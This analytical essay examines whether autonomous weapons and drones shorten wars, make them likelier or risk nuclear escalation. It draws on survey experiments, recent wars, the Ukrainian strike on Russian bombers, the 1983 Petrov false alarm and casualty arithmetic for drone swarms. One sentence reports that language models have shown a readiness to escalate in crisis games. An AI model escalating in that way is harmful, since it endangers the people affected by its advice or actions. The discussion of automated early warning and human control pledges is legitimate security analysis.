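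Attacks on civilians may also fail to end a war. The American political scientist Robert Pape examined 33 strategic bombing campaigns in *Bombing to Win* (1996) and concluded that punishing civilians hardly ever made a government give in. Bombing worked mainly when it convinced the target that its military plans would fail. Gartzke's example of the Allied bombing of cities in the Second World War supports his claim that technologically advanced powers do turn to killing civilians, but Germany fought on until Allied armies had overrun it. Robots might therefore lead to long wars that are deadly for civilians, if governments attack cities hoping for a surrender that does not come.

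### Whether robots make war easier to start

The costs that help to end a war also help to prevent one. If the two estimates are only 0.2 apart, the states settle when their combined costs are 0.3 but fight when those costs are 0.1. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, Walsh and Schulzke (2018) explain the worry about drones in the same terms. Drones lower the costs of war and so narrow the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting, whereas nuclear weapons widen that range by making war terrible.

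This makes it harder to measure whether robots shorten wars. If they cut the costs to 0.1 and double the pace of learning, this extra war lasts one month. The dispute in the earlier table would have led to war anyway, but that war now lasts 2.6 months instead of two. The average length of a war falls from two months to 1.8, even though there are more wars and the original one is longer.

RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation completed in 2023, uses a game-theoretic model of two major powers in a confrontation over a third country to examine the decision to fight. According to the dissertation, autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving the chance of winning, reducing the economic cost of fighting or increasing its political benefit. None of these effects is certain, but each would give America's rivals slightly more reason to attack the third country.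 The dissertation recommends that the United States use technology to improve its own chances of winning and to make mobilisation cheaper, which would make its promise to defend the country more credible.

The dissertation also tested Russian public opinion and found that robotic technology made no significant difference to support for a military intervention in the scenario. Moral arguments had the most influence. This is some evidence against the idea that robots make the public more willing to go to war. It is weaker evidence about Russia's government, which may care about losing soldiers for other reasons and does not need to win a competitive election.

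John Mueller's *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973) found that American support for the Korean and Vietnam wars fell by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties rose tenfold. If that rule still held, robots that cut casualties by 90 percent would keep support about 15 points higher. Later researchers have put more weight on whether the public expects to win.

Survey experiments can separate these influences by changing one detail at a time. In one described by Lawfare, Walsh recruited 1,248 Americans online and randomly assigned each a made-up news story about a possible military operation. The results, published in The American Prospect, showed that using drones to avoid military casualties noticeably increased willingness to use force, while a high chance of failure had only a small effect. Civilian casualties reduced support most, which surprised Walsh. The participants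 were not a random sample of Americans, so the differences in support between the stories are more informative than the overall level.

Walsh and Schulzke's book reports further experiments with the same pattern. Americans preferred drones to crewed aircraft and crewed aircraft to ground troops, whatever the purpose of the mission. Using drones had about as large an effect as other known influences, such as the prospect of success. *Prone to Drone* reports another set of experiments, in which participants thought drones were less risky than ground forces and were therefore more willing to support military action.

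Drones also changed people's expectations about civilian deaths. In one of Walsh and Schulzke's experiments, participants read about planned drone strikes on insurgents in Yemen. Support fell more when it was uncertain whether all the victims would be fighters than when participants learned that the insurgents had never targeted the United States. In another experiment, people objected more to civilian deaths caused by a drone than by a piloted aircraft, even though the number of deaths was the same and the insurgents could not hit the piloted aircraft.

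In these experiments, taking the pilot out of danger made people less tolerant of civilian deaths, which is some evidence against Gartzke's expectation that automation will weaken inhibitions against attacking civilians. But the enemy in the stories was weak and far away. Walsh and Schulzke themselves suspect that Americans would worry less about foreign civilians if the enemy could attack American territory, which is the situation Gartzke has in mind.

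More recent surveys also find that concern for civilians affects public support. *Too Brutal for War* (Herzog, 2026) varied the expected civilian deaths, the effectiveness and the type of weapon in hypothetical strikes, and found that civilian deaths had the strongest influence on Americans' support. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, from the Peace Research Center Prague, describes an experiment in which people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China responded similarly to information about targeting risks, although support was higher in China. However, that experiment asked about approval of the weapons, and people may approve of a weapon without wanting a war.

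Military officers have shown the same preference for drones. In *Remote Controlled Restraint*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) asked officers and members of the public whether they would launch an operation against a hostile state using drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops. Both groups were more willing to use drones when everything else was equal. In another experiment, the public preferred crewed aircraft or troops with a good chance of success to drones with a poor one.

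Real incidents fit this too. Iran had hundreds of crewed aircraft but rarely sent any into Pakistan's airspace. Once it had built up a drone fleet, it sent drones in several times in 2017, and Pakistan shot one down. Such incidents seem less likely to grow into wars, as Lin-Greenberg's war games also found. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Moscow denied having lost an aircraft. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet and a pilot died. Russia bombarded Turkish-backed rebels in Syria, sent a warship to the area and imposed sanctions. (The jet was also worth far more than the drone, so the pilot's death may not explain the whole difference.)

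Robots may therefore cause more small clashes without causing many more wars. Simmons-Edler and colleagues are less reassured, because each clash between major powers carries some risk of escalation. They recommend that states keep a significant number of people on the battlefield, so that aggressors still risk losing lives. They assume that autonomous weapons would kill no more civilians than ordinary war does, so their argument does not depend on the weapons being indiscriminate. Their recommendation would be hard to defend to the public, because a government would have to tell soldiers' families that it could have sent machines but chose not to, partly so that going to war would still mean losing soldiers.

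### Four recent wars

No war has yet pitted two mostly autonomous forces against each other, so the closest evidence comes from wars in which people controlled most of the drones. Some accounts blur the distinction between these drones and autonomous weapons. Perry World House's *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* cites reports that autonomous weapons have made the sides more evenly matched in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. One of its examples is Russia's Lancet drone, although the Lancet was attacking preselected targets.

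| War | Length | Part that drones played | What stopped it or kept it going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | 44 days | Azerbaijan's drones destroyed much of the Armenian side's armour, artillery and air defences | Azerbaijani infantry took a key town, and Russia brokered a ceasefire |
| Ukraine, since 2022 | More than four and a half years by autumn 2026 | Both armies use them in huge numbers at the front and against distant targets | Neither side has broken through or accepted the other's terms |
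| Israel and Iran, 2025 | 12 days | Israel used them alongside crewed aircraft and shot down nearly all of Iran's | Limited aims and American pressure |
| United States and Iran, 2026 | About five and a half weeks to the April ceasefire | Both sides used cheap attack drones alongside missiles, and the United States also used crewed aircraft | Economic damage and Pakistani mediation |

Differences between the wars in the table could explain why their lengths vary so much, without any reference to drones. Israel and Iran have no common border and neither was trying to occupy the other, whereas Russia and Ukraine are fighting over a large territory and Ukraine's independence. All four wars also killed many people, so none of them can show what happens when machines bear nearly all the losses.

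Nagorno-Karabakh comes closest to the prediction of a short war. Azerbaijan attacked on 27 September 2020, and its Turkish and Israeli drones soon made it dangerous for Armenian forces to move or fire heavy weapons. But foot soldiers won the decisive battle, for Shusha, a hilltop town overlooking the region's capital. Armenia accepted a ceasefire within two days of losing the town. By then both sides could see what would happen next, as the bargaining theory requires. But Armenian forces had also lost about 3,800 soldiers, roughly one for every 800 people in Armenia, and these losses may explain the settlement just as well. The ceasefire did not settle the dispute. In September 2023 Azerbaijan took the rest of the region in about a day, and more than 100,000 Armenians fled.

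The war in Ukraine is evidence against the simplest version of Scharre's view, because great suffering has not ended it. The American think tank CSIS estimated that as many as 325,000 Russian and 140,000 Ukrainian soldiers had died by the end of 2025. Russia has kept its army up to strength partly by paying large bonuses to recruits, many of them from poorer regions, which limits the political damage from each death. The number of deaths a government will tolerate therefore depends partly on who is dying.

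Destroying machines has not settled the war in Ukraine. Wirtz cites an estimate that drones accounted for two thirds of the Russian tanks destroyed there, and notes that ten drones costing $500 each can immobilise a $10 million tank. Russia adapted by attacking in small groups on foot or on motorcycles. It has also attacked Ukraine's power stations with drones and missiles since the autumn of 2022, leaving millions of people without heat or light at times, but Ukraine has not surrendered. The attacks on power stations fit the shift to industrial targets that Gartzke predicts, and Pape would expect them to fail to force a surrender.

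Israel's war with Iran in June 2025 was much shorter, even though Israel lost very little. It lost drones but no pilots. About 30 people died in Israel and about 1,000 in Iran. On 22 June the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. The next day Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar, after giving warning, and President Trump announced a ceasefire within hours. Each government could say it had done enough. Gartzke allows for short wars of this kind, in which the stronger side has limited aims, but expects the dispute to continue because the loser has not accepted the result.

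It continued for eight months. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. Iran did not give in, and fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases, ports and energy plants in the Gulf states. One drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on the second day. Shipping almost stopped in the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. Iran could not defeat the American air force, but it could hurt America's allies and the world economy, much as Gartzke expects of a weaker state that cannot reach its enemy's forces.

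The two sides agreed a two-week ceasefire on 7 April, after more than 3,000 people had died in Iran. The ceasefire did not settle the future of Iran's nuclear programme or control of the strait. Talks in Islamabad a few days later ended without a deal, and the United States began to blockade Iranian ports.

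## Whether a robot war would turn nuclear

None of these four wars turned nuclear, although nuclear-armed states fought in three of them. But none had nuclear-armed states on both sides, which is the situation that worries analysts most. Many writers on autonomous weapons expect the robots themselves to do less harm than the nuclear war they might set off.

A robot war could turn nuclear by three main routes, each of which takes several steps.

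| Route | What has to happen | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|
| Robots attack nuclear forces | Conventional robots find and destroy missiles, bombers, submarines or command links, and the owner fires its nuclear weapons before it loses them | Destroying enough of the force to make the owner fear losing all of it |
| A state loses too quickly | Robots defeat its army within days, and its government prefers nuclear war to defeat | Expecting to gain from nuclear use when the enemy can reply |
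| A warning system errs | Software mistakes something harmless for an attack, and leaders launch before anything has landed | Everyone who sees the alarm believing it |

### Finding missiles on land

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a first attack. Land-based missiles on mobile launchers provide some of this capability. Horowitz describes how drones might watch the launchers continuously while software combined the sightings quickly enough to keep track of them.

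An attacker would have to destroy nearly all of a state's nuclear launchers to prevent retaliation. Suppose the state has 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one. On average ten survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 is about one in 38,000. To have an even chance of destroying them all, the attacker needs a 99.3% success rate against each. A small force is much easier to eliminate, since a 90% success rate against each of three launchers gives the attacker a 73% chance of destroying all three. These calculations treat the launchers as independent targets, but an attacker that learned to read their radio traffic might find them all at once.

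Robots could make it easier to hit moving launchers. If a missile takes 20 minutes to arrive, a launcher driving at 30 km/h could be anywhere within 10 km by then. A drone carrying explosives and already circling nearby might reach the launcher in a minute, during which it would move only 500 metres. But the drones would have to stay over enemy territory for hours without being shot down, and small quadcopters cannot fly for that long.

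The owner does not know the attacker's chances, however, and might fire because it overestimates them. It might also mistake an ordinary attack for the start of a disarming one, especially if the same radars and radio links serve its conventional and nuclear forces.

### Undersea drones and missile submarines

Submarines are the most secure nuclear forces because they can stay hidden in the ocean for months. Some analysts expect undersea drones and sensors to end their ability to hide. Horowitz reports that the US Office of Naval Research has collected ocean data and tried to train software to track submarines better than people do. The most promising places to look for submarines are narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain.

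Suppose a drone can hear a quiet submarine within 5 km. A line of 30 drones could cover a strait 300 km wide, but a patrol area of 3 million square kilometres, a little smaller than India, would need about 38,000. A navy watching the strait would know where a submarine was when it passed, but a day later, at 10 km/h, the submarine could be anywhere within 240 km. Searching the half-circle of ocean it could have reached would take more than 1,100 drones.

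The drones could try to follow the submarine instead. That takes energy, and the undersea gliders that can stay out for months move at only about 1 km/h. A drone also has to report what it finds. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so it must either surface or send sound signals, which could give it away. Horowitz doubts that such drones will make the oceans transparent enough to undermine missile submarines. He thinks monitoring even British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known chokepoints, would take too many sensors without advances in batteries and electronics as well as AI.

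These are good reasons to doubt that missile submarines will soon be exposed in the open ocean. They are less reassuring for a navy like Britain's, which normally has only one armed missile submarine on patrol, because a single successful pursuit could remove its deterrent. Submarines in port are easier targets. Starchak (2025), in *Ukraine’s Drone Attack on Russia’s Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*, warns that an attack like Ukraine's on Russian bombers could also hit missile submarines at their docks.

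### The strike on Russia's bombers

Ukraine's attack of 1 June 2025 is the best test so far of what happens when cheap drones hit nuclear-capable forces. Reuters' *Satellite imagery shows Ukraine attack destroyed and damaged Russian bombers* (2025) reports that the 117 drones took off from containers close to their targets. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) lists five target bases, one of which, Ukrainka, escaped because the munitions exploded on the way.

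Estimates of the damage differ widely. The Security Service of Ukraine, which carried out the attack, claims in *June 1, 2025* that it destroyed 41 aircraft. Satellite images and drone footage reviewed in The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* point to a much lower number, as does Liang's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (2025). The NATO figure below comes from Fratsyvir's *Russia’s nuclear deterrent against US not 'significantly' affected by Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb*.

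| Estimate | Aircraft destroyed |
|---|---|
| Security Service of Ukraine | 41 |
| The Insider | 15 in satellite images, up to 23 in drone footage |
| NATO | 10 to 13 |
| Liang | 12, made up of seven Tu-95MS and four Tu-22M3 bombers and a cargo aircraft |
| US officials | About 10 |

The lower figures are more credible because they are based on images or come from governments that did not carry out the attack. Even so, destroying a dozen large aircraft with 117 small drones was remarkable, and Russia no longer makes either type of bomber.

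The attack barely reduced Russia's ability to retaliate. By Starchak's figures, Russia had between 60 and 73 heavy strategic bombers at the start of 2025, and bombers made up 12% to 13% of its nuclear weapons carriers. The seven Tu-95MS it lost were therefore a little over 1% of those carriers. Ukraine claimed to have disabled up to 34% of the strategic bombers, but even that would be about 4% of the carriers.

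Russia responded with conventional weapons. On the night of 5–6 June it launched more than 400 drones and more than 40 missiles at Ukraine. The EurAsian Times reports that the strike looked so routine that Russian military bloggers did not at first recognise it as retaliation. On 11 June the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the country's nuclear deterrent had "not suffered significant damage". According to B92, he also accused Washington and London of involvement and warned that such acts could hypothetically lead to a serious confrontation between nuclear powers.

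Russia had widened its stated conditions for nuclear use in November 2024. One condition, quoted in USCC's *The Kremlin’s Nuclear Rhetoric Failed*, is reliable information about a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross the Russian border. Ukraine's drones took off inside Russia, so they did not meet this condition. Another condition is an attack on important sites whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. By playing down the damage, Ryabkov was in effect saying that the attack did not meet this condition either.

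### How far one case reaches

Starchak concludes that an attack on Russia's bombers no longer carries a risk of nuclear retaliation in practice, because Russia now uses them mainly to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine. That change in use explains Russia's restraint well, but this one attack is too little evidence that the risk is gone. Even if such a strike had a 30% chance of leading to nuclear use, seven in ten would pass without it. It would take 59 similar strikes, all without a nuclear response, to be 95% confident that the risk from each was below 5%.

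Ukrainian drones also damaged bombers at the Engels base in 2022 and an early-warning radar at Armavir, in southern Russia, in May 2024. Russia did not use nuclear weapons after either attack. These cases make it harder to argue that any attack on nuclear forces leads to nuclear war, but they all involve the same two countries. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so it could not have followed up with a nuclear first strike. If American drones destroyed a tenth of China's mobile missiles, China would have to consider whether nuclear warheads were about to follow.

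The strike also showed that relying on fear of nuclear retaliation can leave forces exposed. Starchak says the bombers stood in the open partly because Russian planners assumed that the possible nuclear response would deter any attack. After earlier attacks on Engels, Russia had moved some of the bombers to Olenya and to Belaya, which is thousands of kilometres from Ukraine, but the distance did not help against drones that arrived by lorry. All the aircraft confirmed destroyed were at those two bases.

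Russia could replace the lost bombers with additional missiles or submarines. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. A conventional drone attack could therefore contribute to an uninspected nuclear build-up.

### Losing a conventional war too quickly

A government might also use nuclear weapons because its army is losing, even if its nuclear forces are safe, but it would have to believe that using them would leave it better off. Suppose it counts defeat as a loss of 40, a ceasefire brought about by a limited nuclear strike as a loss of 10, and nuclear retaliation as a loss of 100. It expects to gain by striking only if it thinks the chance of retaliation is below one third. If defeat would end the regime and count as a loss of 80, it expects to gain at any chance below about 78%.

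Whether the loser uses nuclear weapons depends more on what it stands to lose than on how quickly it is defeated. A winner that stops at a disputed island gives the loser much less reason to use them and risk retaliation than one that marches on its capital.

Speed can still raise the risk of nuclear war by leaving less time to negotiate a bearable defeat. Horowitz describes a government that fears it will lose too fast to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. It might authorise local commanders to launch them, or plan to launch as soon as its sensors indicate an attack. Either precaution makes an accident more likely, even if the army never collapses.

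But nuclear-armed states have always had to plan for conventional wars going badly, as Horowitz also points out, so a robot army's success would not necessarily catch them unprepared. In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, called for limited nuclear options that could help manage escalation in a conventional war between great powers, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). Such options might deter a losing state from using nuclear weapons first, or they might make a small nuclear exchange seem easier to control than it is.

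India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, fought for four days in May 2025. Both sides used drones, and India struck air bases deep inside Pakistan, including one near the headquarters that oversees Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The fighting ended in a ceasefire, which is some evidence that two nuclear-armed states can stop a fast conflict. But neither army was close to collapse, so Pakistan never had to choose between defeat and using nuclear weapons.

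### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, computers at a Soviet command centre near Moscow indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. The warning came from a satellite system called Oko. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on watch, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had probably caused the false alarm.

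Petrov did not know this at the time. He later explained that a real surprise attack would hardly begin with only five missiles, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. His doubt was valuable because it drew on things the satellites did not measure, such as what an American president might be trying to do.

A robot battle that had already begun would make a false nuclear alarm much harder to dismiss, because an alarm is more likely to be genuine when a real attack is more likely. Suppose a warning system raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000 and never misses a real attack. In quiet times, the chance of a real attack on any given day might be one in a million, so an alarm has only about a 0.1% chance of being genuine. In a severe crisis, the daily chance might be one in 1,000, and the same alarm is then 50% likely to be genuine.

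Horowitz says nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. This may overstate the danger. Petrov could not order a launch, so his superiors would have had to believe the alarm too. Nobody knows whether they would have, but they would have had only minutes to decide, at a very tense time. The Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

Modern software might raise fewer false alarms, but engineers would have to train it mostly on simulated attacks, because there is no large collection of real ones. An enemy or a third party might also hack it or feed it false signals. The software could cause a disaster just by misreading a sensor, even if it lacked the readiness to escalate that language models have shown in crisis games.

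People may also stop doubting software that is usually right. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which participants who monitored a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than those with no aid. They missed events the aid had not flagged and followed its advice when other evidence contradicted it. In the example, if a watch officer wrongly accepts one false alarm in 20, a false report reaches the country's leaders about once every 55 years. If the officer comes to trust the machine and accepts half, one reaches them every five and a half years.

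### Why some states may automate more than others

Horowitz (2026) argues that secure nuclear forces make states more careful with AI, because a state that expects its submarines to survive can wait to find out whether an alarm is real. Such a state has little to gain from software that reacts faster but might be wrong. If a state fears losing its weapons or its leaders in the first few minutes, it has more reason to accept the risk of error, because waiting could leave it unable to retaliate.

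Horowitz uses this to explain why American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in the core of their nuclear systems, and why North Korea or Pakistan might be more tempted. Russia has announced a nuclear-armed undersea drone, Poseidon, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. A dictator who distrusts the army might also prefer machines to officers who could refuse an order.

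Russia is a difficult case for the argument, because it has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals. Horowitz argues that Russia sees itself as weaker than the United States in conventional forces and so relies more on nuclear weapons. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, since a state with thousands of warheads can count as either secure or insecure.

The Soviet Perimeter system, often called the "Dead Hand", shows that a country's fear of losing its leaders can matter as much as how many weapons it has. The Soviet Union already had tens of thousands of warheads when it built the system. Accounts differ, but most say Perimeter would look for signs of a nuclear attack and try to contact the general staff. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send up rockets to transmit the order. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it,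 later argued that it made a hasty launch less likely, because leaders who were sure of retaliation even after their deaths did not have to act on an uncertain warning. The risk was that the system might mistake another disaster for an attack.

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argued in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that states are more likely to accept risky automation when they fear losing their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. They also thought that well-designed automation could make nuclear operations more reliable and give leaders more time. For example, if warheads take 25 minutes to arrive, detecting and checking them takes ten, and sending a launch order takes five, leaders have ten minutes to decide. If automation halved the time those two steps take, leaders would have 17.5 minutes. Putting nuclear weapons on long-endurance robots might also help the weapons survive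 an attack, but a nuclear weapon with no crew is easier to hack or lose control of.

Seven and a half extra minutes would help, but a secure second strike gives leaders much more time because they do not have to respond before the warheads land. Protecting submarines and command posts therefore does more to guard against false alarms than faster software does. Conventional robots could make a state doubt its second strike, which would give it a reason to automate its nuclear response even if no robot ever destroyed a missile. Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack would then extend to machines that nobody can reason with in time.

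### Pledges to keep people in charge

Several nuclear-armed states have said that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions" by the president on nuclear use. Britain and France have made similar commitments. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*).

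Petrov's job was to judge the alarm, not to decide on a launch, so software could replace an officer like him without breaking the Biden–Xi agreement, as long as a person gave the final order. The American promise is wider because it also covers the information that reaches the president.

The UN General Assembly tried to set a broader standard in December 2025 with resolution 80/23, which is not legally binding. It called for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. According to RSIS, a Singaporean research institute, the United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored the possible benefits of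 AI, and Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves first.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that some governments may not want to give such assurances, because AI could make their nuclear threats more effective. On 31 July 2025, the former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev invoked the Dead Hand during an exchange of insults with President Trump. The next day, Trump announced that he was sending two nuclear submarines to "appropriate regions" (Meduza, 2025).

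In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The Chinese account of the meeting also included a statement that AI must stay under human control. After the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). His remarks did not mention nuclear weapons specifically. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

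As of November 2026, governments had made no formal commitment to renounce AI systems that could launch nuclear weapons on their own, according to Perry World House. Lonergan points out that the September arrangements also have no means of verification or enforcement. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the general principle into operational safeguards. One such safeguard might require a watch officer to check any alarm against a second kind of sensor, as Petrov did with the ground radars. Horowitz suggests an agreement that would let states use AI in early warning but require a human decision to launch. He expects the states least sure of their second strike, which also have the most reason to automate, to be the least willing to sign it.

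## What forecasts of rapid mass killing assume

Nuclear war is the deadliest possible result of a robot war, but some researchers think robots could kill on a very large scale without it if a government or armed group sent enough of them against people. Their forecasts range from tens of thousands of deaths to human extinction. Most of that range comes from different assumptions about four numbers.

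### The four numbers

The number of people a robot attack kills is

deaths = robots built × share that arrive × share that find a person × share that kill.

Each share counts only the robots that got through the stage before. If a state builds 1,000 drones, half of them arrive, half of those find someone and half of those kill, 125 people die. (A weapon that killed several people at once would make the last number greater than one, but most of the forecasts assume one death per drone at best.)

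Because the numbers are multiplied together, one low share limits the whole result. Sending ten times as many drones achieves nothing more if a new jammer cuts the share that arrive to a tenth of what it was. A forecaster who leaves out a share is in effect assuming it is 100%.

### What carries each forecast

The largest forecast depends on price. In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, Alexey Turchin (2018) asked what it would take for drones to kill everyone. The title refers to *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film about tiny drones that recognise and kill people, made by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology. Turchin assumed ten billion people, one drone for each, and a 100% success rate at every stage. The cheapest camera drones then cost $30, so the total was $300 billion. He thought a superpower would pay at most $100 billion, or $10 per drone,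 and calculated that mass production might bring the price down to about $1.30.

Prices have not gone that way. The small attack drones that dominate the war in Ukraine cost about $500 each, according to Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety. At that price, Turchin's ten billion drones would cost $5 trillion.

Even if every drone killed its target, many people might survive. If each drone chose a victim at random, without knowing whom the others had already attacked, ten billion drones would miss about 37% of a population of ten billion. Reaching nearly everyone would take about 23 drones per person.

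Turchin thought drones alone were unlikely to cause human extinction, and put the chance at about 1%. It would require very cheap drones, defences that lag behind them, general-purpose AI that arrives years later than AI good enough for small drones, and states that build swarms as strategic weapons against civilians. He thought robots were much more likely to add to the destruction in a world war also fought with nuclear and biological weapons.

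Turchin's 1% is a judgement. He did not derive it from his four conditions or specify a time period for it. If all four conditions had to hold, and each had an independent 50% chance, the probability would be about 6%. At 10% each, it would be 0.01%. Similarly, no measurement supports the figure of 60 seconds in the "60 Second War" scenario, and a drone flying at 40 metres a second covers only 2.4 km in that time.

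Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute also reasons from price, but allows for failure. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020), he supposes that drones cost $100 each, that transport doubles this, and that half of them succeed. Each death then costs $400, so 100,000 deaths take 200,000 drones and cost $40 million. The 50% is the product of all three shares, so if they were equal, each would have to be about 79%.

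The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who showed *Slaughterbots* to diplomats at the UN, thinks the number of robots matters most. In *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, Russell (2022) expects small home-made attacks to raise the death toll of an atrocity from two figures to three, which is terrible but well below the threshold for mass harm. He is more worried about swarms that could cause tens of thousands of casualties and eventually millions. He expects devices a few centimetres across, a million of which would fit in one shipping container. Because the weapons would be autonomous, a small group could use them without having to find a million pilots.

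The upper end of Russell's range, a million casualties from a million devices, would require nearly every device to hit somebody, while the lower end, tens of thousands of casualties, would require only a few in every hundred to do so.

Zachary Kallenborn, an American analyst of drone warfare, also relies on numbers. In *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), he argues that a swarm can pass any threshold for mass casualties because its owner can always add more drones. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he noted that Intel had flown 2,018 drones at once in 2018, and wrote that the same number armed with bombs could certainly cause mass casualties. He is much less confident about how many would get through, which is partly why he thinks swarms would make a poor deterrent.

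Choussat's forecast depends on how long drones could besiege a city and how well its residents would cope, neither of which is in the formula. He imagines drones spread through the city, where they keep threatening anyone who moves. Many people would die at first, but he expects the following weeks to be worse, because survivors could not leave shelter and food and medical help could not reach them. If 20,000 drones attacked a city of one million and one in ten killed one person, 2,000 people would die. If 1% of the residents then died for lack of food, water or treatment, that would add 10,000 deaths, spread over weeks rather than hours.

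### Casualties per drone in Ukraine

Data from the war in Ukraine can be used to check some of these assumptions. Ukrainian drones killed or severely wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between January and 27 October 2026, according to defence ministry figures reported in *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (Rushton, 2026). In September, drones caused 32,739 of Russia's 46,230 casualties, or about 70%.

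Most of these drones are small, remotely piloted FPVs ("first-person view"). Ukraine will make 8 to 9 million of them in 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*. At that rate, factories had made about 7 million by 27 October, when 82% of the year had passed, which is one casualty for every 23 drones. In July, President Zelensky gave a larger figure of 10 million drones of all kinds a year, reported in Struck-Feshchenko (2026), *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*. That figure gives one casualty for every 27 drones.

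Ukrainian commanders say that up to 70% of Russian casualties are now deaths, according to *Russia's Soldiers Are Increasingly Dying Instead of Being Wounded*, a report by the Ukrainian state outlet UNITED24 Media. Killing one soldier takes about 33 FPV drones if 70% of casualties die, and 46 if only half do.

Choussat writes that 75% of some types of drone never reach their targets. If that failure rate holds for FPV drones generally, the rest of the formula follows.

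| Stage | Share | Left of 1,000 drones |
|---|---|---|
| Built | | 1,000 |
| Arrive | 25% | 250 |
| Find and hit a person | 17% | 43 |
| Kill | 70% | 30 |

The overall rate of about 3% is rough. The casualty count may be too high because Ukraine is counting its enemy's losses and rewards units for verified hits with points they can exchange for equipment. Units must record every hit on video, which limits invention but may not stop two of them from claiming the same soldier. The count also includes casualties caused by other kinds of drone. The drone total includes many FPVs that hit vehicles or buildings and some that are still in storage, so the rate for drones that pilots aim at people must be higher than 3%.

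The rate also changes with conditions. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* that the number of troops Ukraine's drone forces hit in a day fell from 688 to 437 when Russia attacked in fog on 13 November. That is a 36% drop, even though the attacking soldiers were out in the open.

More drones have not brought proportionally more casualties either. The Ukrainian procurement agency delivered almost 3.7 times as many drones in 2026 as in the same period of 2025 (Powers, 2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*). By Ukraine's count, Russian losses from all causes averaged about 35,000 a month in 2025, so September's 46,230 was only about a third higher. Drone casualties in September were slightly below the March peak of almost 34,000. Russian troops now attack in small groups and keep tanks out of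 a zone that reaches 20 km from the front. When people adapt like this, the three shares in the formula fall as the number of drones rises, but the formula treats them as fixed.

*Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again* (Rushton, 2026) reports that Russia lost 2,980 troops on 8 November 2026, its worst day so far. If drones caused 70% of those losses and 70% of the casualties died, drones killed about 1,500 people that day. So the largest drone war in history has come close to the threshold for mass harm on its worst day, along a front more than 1,000 km long.

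### How far the forecasts depart from this

The next table applies the 3% rate to the number of drones in each forecast.

| Source | Drones | Forecast | Deaths at Ukraine's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turchin | 10 billion | Everyone dies | 300 million |
| Russell | 1 million | Tens of thousands of casualties, eventually millions | 30,000 |
| Aguirre | 200,000 | 100,000 deaths | 6,000 |
| Kallenborn | 2,018 | Mass casualties | 60 |

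Turchin's extreme case assumes about 33 times the Ukrainian rate of three deaths per 100 drones, and Aguirre's assumes about 17 times that rate. At the Ukrainian rate, killing ten billion people would take 330 billion drones, which at $500 each would cost more than the world's annual output. Only the lower of Russell's two figures is consistent with the war in Ukraine. Kallenborn is right that more drones can always make up for a low rate, but an armed version of Intel's drone display would probably kill dozens of people, or hundreds if it surprised a crowd.

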